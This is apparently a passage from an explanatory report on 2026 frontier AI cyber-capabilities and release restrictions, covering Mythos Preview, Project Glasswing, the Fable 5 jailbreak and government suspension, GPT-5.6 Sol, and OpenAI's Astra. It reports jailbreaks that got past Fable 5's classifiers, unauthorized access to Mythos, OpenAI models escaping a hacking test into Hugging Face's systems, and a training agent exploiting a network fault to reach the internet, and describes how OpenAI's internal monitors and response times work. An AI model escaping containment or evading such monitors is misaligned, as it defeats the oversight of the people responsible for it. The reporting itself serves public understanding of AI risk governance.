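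The system card covers some of these tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more results from Anthropic's own researchers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a simulated attack on a company network and described it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Academic researchers built another test, ExploitGym, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported its results in May.

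| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a description | 83 percent | 67 percent |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into working exploits | 181 exploits | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz | Crash about 1,000 open-source projects, as severely as possible | Full control of 10 programs | Full control of none |
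| AISI's network attack | Complete 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours | 22 steps on average; finished 3 times in 10 | 16 steps on average; never finished |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 157 | 15 |

The Firefox result is the most striking, but it needs the most careful interpretation. Anthropic took 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found and gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each. The model had to work out which crashes were useful, then write an exploit that copied a secret file. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. Almost all of the 181 successful exploits used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

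AISI's simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. The Decoder reported that the version AISI first tested was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

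Anthropic also tested the model on current software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

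Cheng and colleagues say that this skill at writing complete exploits worried Anthropic most and was one of its main reasons for the restriction. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this skill, which came from general improvements in coding and in working without supervision. Every leading developer was pursuing the same improvements, so there was little reason to expect Anthropic to remain the only one with such a model for long.

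### The argument that defenders should go first

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone at once, attackers would probably have gained more than defenders at first. Someone with a working exploit can attack the same day, while a defender who learns of the same flaw has to confirm it, write a patch, test it and get users to install it. Even after a patch is published, attackers can build an exploit for the flaw and use it against everyone who has not updated, and Mythos Preview could build those exploits too.

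Anthropic gave the model to defenders first so that they could repair flaws in the most widely used software before attackers had an equivalent model. Withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place for the next developer's model to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to less careful developers.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use such models to fix code before it ships. They cite as a precedent fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them.

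Anthropic had a stronger case for delay than OpenAI had for GPT-2. OpenAI wanted to give researchers time to discuss and study the model, whereas Anthropic's partners had the specific job of patching flaws, and outsiders could count some of the results. But the argument holds only if defenders patch a good share of the flaws before attackers get a similar model, and if only approved users have access to Mythos Preview.

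### Who got access

Anthropic started the programme, called Project Glasswing, with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's classifiers flagged possible misuse, such as writing computer worms, but did not block the requests, because a defender may need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. In a general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most requests for exploits.

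On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a programme with three levels of access, which any security team could apply to join.

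Members of a private Discord group reportedly got around the restriction on Mythos Preview on its first day, April 7, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, a Fortune article drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had taken from another company to guess where the model was hosted. About two weeks later they reportedly still had access and had been using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

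David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that if a Discord group had gained access, China already had too, but he offered no evidence for this. The group had used a hosted model and did not have the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, which Meta could not do after LLaMA leaked. But Anthropic first had to notice the group, and a classifier that looks for harmful requests won't catch an unapproved person making harmless ones.

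### Flaws found and flaws patched

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not report how many the partners had fixed in total.

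Anthropic's public figures for open-source software show how far patching lagged. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the May counts of reports and patches from the company's dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November counts come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which also includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
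|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number that Anthropic had reported and did not know to be patched roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce, but a flaw counts as patched once a fix exists, even if few users have installed it.

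People could not check and fix flaws as fast as the model found them. Outside security firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 unchecked to maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had to weed out any false alarms themselves. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By June the company was shifting its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

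By November, the outside firms had confirmed that 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed were real, including many that Anthropic had not yet reported. The severity ratings are less reliable. In April, contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later found that, among flaws assessed by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

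Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them. So other people were finding a few of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited in a queue, and attackers could have found them too.

### How soon comparable models appeared

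On April 30, 23 days after the limited release of Mythos Preview, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

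The gap was wider than that comparison suggested. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that partners used was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Many early comparisons had used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests so easy that both models scored near the top.

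ExploitBench is a newer and harder test of whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. Only one other model gained full control, in two cases and with the help of special software. Defenders got a head start over anyone using public models to write exploits, but their lead in finding flaws is much less certain.

### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

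Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security startup AISLE, tested small, cheap models, most of which anyone could download, on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had presented as a highlight. One small model also worked out the full logic of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Fort, whose company sells a system built around models, concluded that such a system matters more than the model itself.

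Fort had given the models the relevant piece of code, while Mythos Preview had to find it among all the other code. Fort acknowledged this, and after a reader's challenge he also ran the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Only one model correctly recognised in all three runs that the flaw was gone. A tool that keeps reporting repaired code as broken would give maintainers too many false alarms to handle. None of the small models showed that it could find and exploit a flaw from start to finish.

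Curl offers better support for the objection. It is a widely used program for transferring data, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the surge in flaws found in other software came from a better model and how much from the money Anthropic and others were spending on the search.

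If Fort is right, defenders could have found many of the flaws without Mythos Preview, and Project Glasswing was less necessary than Anthropic suggested. But that does not make a general release safer. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits, which attackers need and which, as Fort observes, defenders need less often. Withholding the model therefore hindered attackers more than it hindered most defenders. Those defenders still lost something, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves scarce reviewers' time.

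### Favoured companies and commercial motives

Anthropic's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which already had large security teams. Lindner feared that smaller companies would suffer most from AI-assisted attacks. At least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Fort worried about putting an important defence behind one company's API.

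Anthropic replied that a repair to Windows, Firefox or Linux protects everyone who uses it. This is a good reason to start with the makers of shared software, and it applies better to the partners chosen in June than to a bank checking its own systems. Such repairs do little for a small company that runs its own custom code or installs updates late. Anthropic pointed such companies to its public models and released a tool that uses them to scan code and suggest patches.

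OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". The security expert Bruce Schneier, who sells no competing model, called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust data it would not release (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic did benefit from the attention and planned to charge partners once their free credits ran out, but it also gave up general sales of its strongest model. AISI's tests and the academic benchmarks support its main claim about exploits, so the case for the restriction does not depend on Anthropic's word alone. Its claims about unpatched flaws still largely do, because publishing the details would help attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its findings, which will let outsiders check later that the findings were not changed,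 but outsiders cannot yet check how serious the flaws are.

### What would have ended the restriction

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model. On May 22 it wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, and on June 2 it wrote that it still needed "highly robust" ones.

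Later in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of similar ability with safeguards that blocked or limited risky uses. The company had never specified how it would test the safeguards, what result they had to reach or who would decide. Outsiders therefore could not check whether Anthropic had met the April condition or relaxed it.

A safeguard standard also does not address the question Anthropic's argument raised. If the purpose was to give defenders time, the restriction should have lasted until they had used it, or until attackers could get the same help elsewhere. A rule that withheld the model until maintainers had patched most of the reported flaws would still have been in force in November, and might never have ended, because the models kept finding more. Anthropic could have avoided this by counting only flaws reported by a fixed date.

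Anthropic could also have tied the end of the restriction to its own deadline for publishing the details of a flaw, which is at most 135 days after it reports the flaw to the people responsible. Once the details are public, attackers can use them even without the model. For flaws reported on launch day, that limit fell on August 20. If the rule had instead been based on competitors' models, the end date would have depended on the choice of test. The restriction could have ended on April 30 based on AISI's first comparison with GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI's index still showed a clear gap in June.

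## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: the government steps in

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with Mythos-level abilities, to the public on June 9, 2026, after judging its own safeguards good enough. Three days later the US government restricted the model after researchers reported a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers. No developer had previously withdrawn a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) because people could get past its safeguards. Later that month OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved.

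| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on reviewing models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
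| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 9 | OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 on general release |

### An executive order without a finished threshold

In late May, the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the June 2 order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury and the security agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with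 officials. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that its section on new models did not authorize compulsory licensing.

The 60 days ran until August 1, so officials had no finished threshold to apply in June. Outsiders would have struggled to check one anyway, because the tests behind it were to be classified. The planned threshold also covered only what a model can do. The order did not specify how well a model's safeguards must hold or when a model already on sale must be withdrawn, and these were the two matters in dispute ten days later.

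### The safeguards on Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Members of Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 had classifiers that passed requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Only these safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities that Anthropic had withheld in April.

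With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, though nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those tests. Outsiders in a bug bounty did try, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. That is a short trial for a product with a mass audience, because a thousand users together spend that long with it in just over an hour. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

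Anthropic disclosed AISI's result at launch and wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely, and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help. Its launch announcement did not specify what kind of jailbreak would lead it to withdraw the model.

### The directive of June 12

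Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after the launch, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, then raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reported that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

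The two sides describe June 12 differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

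Commerce treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even when this happens inside the United States, so the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they signed in, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

A rule based on nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal, but it fits an earlier concern about foreign access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the directive, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had since revoked that access. The NSA was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5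 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The jailbreak probably determined when the directive was issued, but it was not the only reason for it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, carried out such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other departments had reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the rules did not require them to.

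Lawyers doubted that export law applied here. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers Lutnick cited were not designed for online services. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the weights of such models stay on American servers while foreigners use them, and that nobody has settled whether this counts as an export.

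### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model offered to hundreds of millions of people. It suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and said tests had shown Fable 5's safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

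Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

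Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor, also concluded that the findings showed no capability that other public models lacked. On June 14 he published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that defenders use such demonstrations to understand flaws and protect their systems. He said only the restricted Mythos models could turn those flaws into fully autonomous attacks. Defense One (2026) reported that the signatories also wanted the government to make rules through a public process and to give companies time to fix a problem before punishing them.

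Stamos went further in late June, saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the directive (ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)). His narrower claim has better support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic had given her the report and also ran the published comparison with other models. Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that could be used to check her assessment or Anthropic's comparison.

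Critics of Anthropic worried more about what another jailbreak might produce than about what this one had. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety pointed out in its newsletter *AISN #75* that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release. If people could easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 could expose the public to much the same danger. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

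Anthropic answered that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. Someone who gets a harmless answer that should have been blocked may therefore be no closer to getting a dangerous one. Amazon's findings fit that description, so they are weak grounds for withdrawing the model. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak supports the critics better, because such a jailbreak could erase most of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had published that result three days before the directive, and it says the government had explicitly approved the release.

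Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that report is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use it. According to Reddie, the permission covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The public regained access to Fable 5 the next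 day, after almost three weeks without it.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

Under the other terms, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it would release current and later models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

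Neither side announced beforehand what the new classifier had to achieve. Anthropic published the 99 percent figure after the controls were lifted, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether 95 percent would have been enough, or whether the promises about later models mattered more. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

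Anthropic acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The proposal set no score at which a model would be withdrawn. For the most severe class, Anthropic promised to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example of that class was a jailbreak that someone was already using to devastate power grids or banks, so a threshold for withdrawal at that level would have come too late.

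The first criterion could support an earlier trigger. A developer might promise to restrict a model if testers used a jailbreak to complete an attack that no other public model could complete, and the developer did not fix the fault within 48 hours. It would lift the restriction once independent testers could no longer repeat the result. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's report would not have triggered this rule, but a working universal jailbreak probably would have. Like other rules based on marginal risk, this one would weaken as competitors released stronger models.

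### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. The US government had not previously asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI opened the model to roughly 20 unnamed customers. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report carried by Hiru News.

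Concern about the model's ability prompted this request, not any reported jailbreak or misuse. OpenAI did have a published standard for assessing that ability. Under its safety framework, it rated Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models, "High" for cybersecurity, below the top level, "Critical". In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome browser is built, Sol found bugs and parts of exploits but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks that used 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, but it does not give the number found.

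The administration seems to have used a different measure. After the Fable directive, an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government, so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. Sol could therefore fall short of OpenAI's top threshold and still meet the official's, depending on which test the government chose. The official named no test or score. The order's framework did not exist yet, and neither did the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September.

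OpenAI's own stated reason for releasing the model in phases was that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But it objected to government-approved access as a lasting arrangement, because such access kept the model from defenders and other users who needed it. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a general release.

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had agreed to it while Anthropic's public model was still offline. Kessler later told Congress that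 companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release on July 9, after 13 days of limited release. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but Fortune (2026) noted that he did not detail them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government's testers found a fault that OpenAI repaired. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated the day of the general release, still rated the model High for cybersecurity.

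The order would not have set a deadline either. Its 30-day limit applies to the government's review of a model before trusted partners receive it. GPT-5.6 was already with its trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long a model can stay at that stage.

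## OpenAI's Astra in 2026: the first model past the company's highest threshold

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two levels in its safety framework, but the government still asked for a limited release. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model it rated "Critical", the upper level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has decided what protections the model needs. OpenAI announced the rating on September 1, 2026, and released Astra two days later.

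### High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), covers models' ability to make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High if it significantly increases a known risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat.

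| Level for cybersecurity | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Without human help, write working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well as before release; a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

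OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but the scores alone don't determine whether it has. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Under its framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing a standard. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient. The framework also lists the halt under "guidelines" and allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once the safeguards are good enough.

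This wording was still in force in the summer of 2026. In May, OpenAI published a second framework, on complying with California and EU law, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so when it rated Astra, and its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version.

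OpenAI may also lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must rigorously confirm this, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival's safeguards are weak. If they stopped 60 percent of attacks, OpenAI's would only have to stop 61 percent. The Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release can affect its decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its August posts on Astra or when it announced the rating.

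When Version 2 came out, one critic wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update, Fortune (2025) reported. Others objected that the framework no longer covered persuasion. OpenAI answered that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the risk through usage rules and investigations. The framework therefore no longer covered machine-written propaganda, one of the dangers for which OpenAI had held back GPT-2.

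### The warning of August 7

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its coming models would probably reach its High level of cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On the night of August 6, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

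OpenAI also suspended any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights. Work that met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

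The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI had a reasonable case for not halting. It had not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it might be, and the framework calls for extra safeguards during development when a model is forecast to reach Critical.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that nobody was monitoring the one that escaped because the company had underestimated it. Astra was not involved, but the break-in and the warning about Astra came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Most of the halted work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

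| Work | How long it stopped | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of models intended for release, including Astra | Two weeks | The July break-in |
| Astra work that did not meet the new controls | From August 7, until each piece of work complied | A possible Critical rating |
| The largest planned training run | On hold on August 18; restarted August 28 | New safety and security requirements for training |
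| Training and testing of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training reached the internet |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) presented the two-week pause as part of a slowdown prompted by both the break-in and Astra's abilities. On September 1, the company linked the pause to the break-in alone. The clearest effect of the threshold was the partial suspension of August 7. A significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold on August 18, and safety research was to resume first.

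OpenAI also said it had delayed parts of Astra's release. It had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't calculate the delay and can only count the 27 days between the first warning and the release.

### Monitoring and its computing cost

OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. After August 7, OpenAI applied the monitoring to all internal use of Astra that involved tools.

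OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it monitors. Inference is the work of running a model to produce output. If a task takes 1,000 hours of chip time, monitoring adds about 200. This is a substantial addition, but it applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

The 30-minute rule has more of the parts of a pause threshold than the rule on Critical models does, because it sets a trigger, a deadline and an action. But it applies to individual pieces of work inside the company and doesn't determine whether customers can use a model.

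On September 20, an agent practising search tasks used a fault in the network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff overran it by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

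### The tests behind the Critical rating

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the test of known Chrome flaws on which Mythos Preview had gained full control in about half the cases. Because a perfect score can mean that a model saw the answers during training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and in the process it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

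The definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws, so tests with known flaws could not establish that Astra met it. Experts therefore tested the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built a complete browser attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several new flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. GPT-5.6 Sol had not managed a complete browser attack on its own.

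The definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described successes against two in detail. It could have argued that this was not enough and kept the High rating. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter rating, but the decision also shows how much the threshold depends on judgment. Another company with the same results could have kept the High rating to protect a launch, and it would not have broken the rule.

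### Safeguards at release

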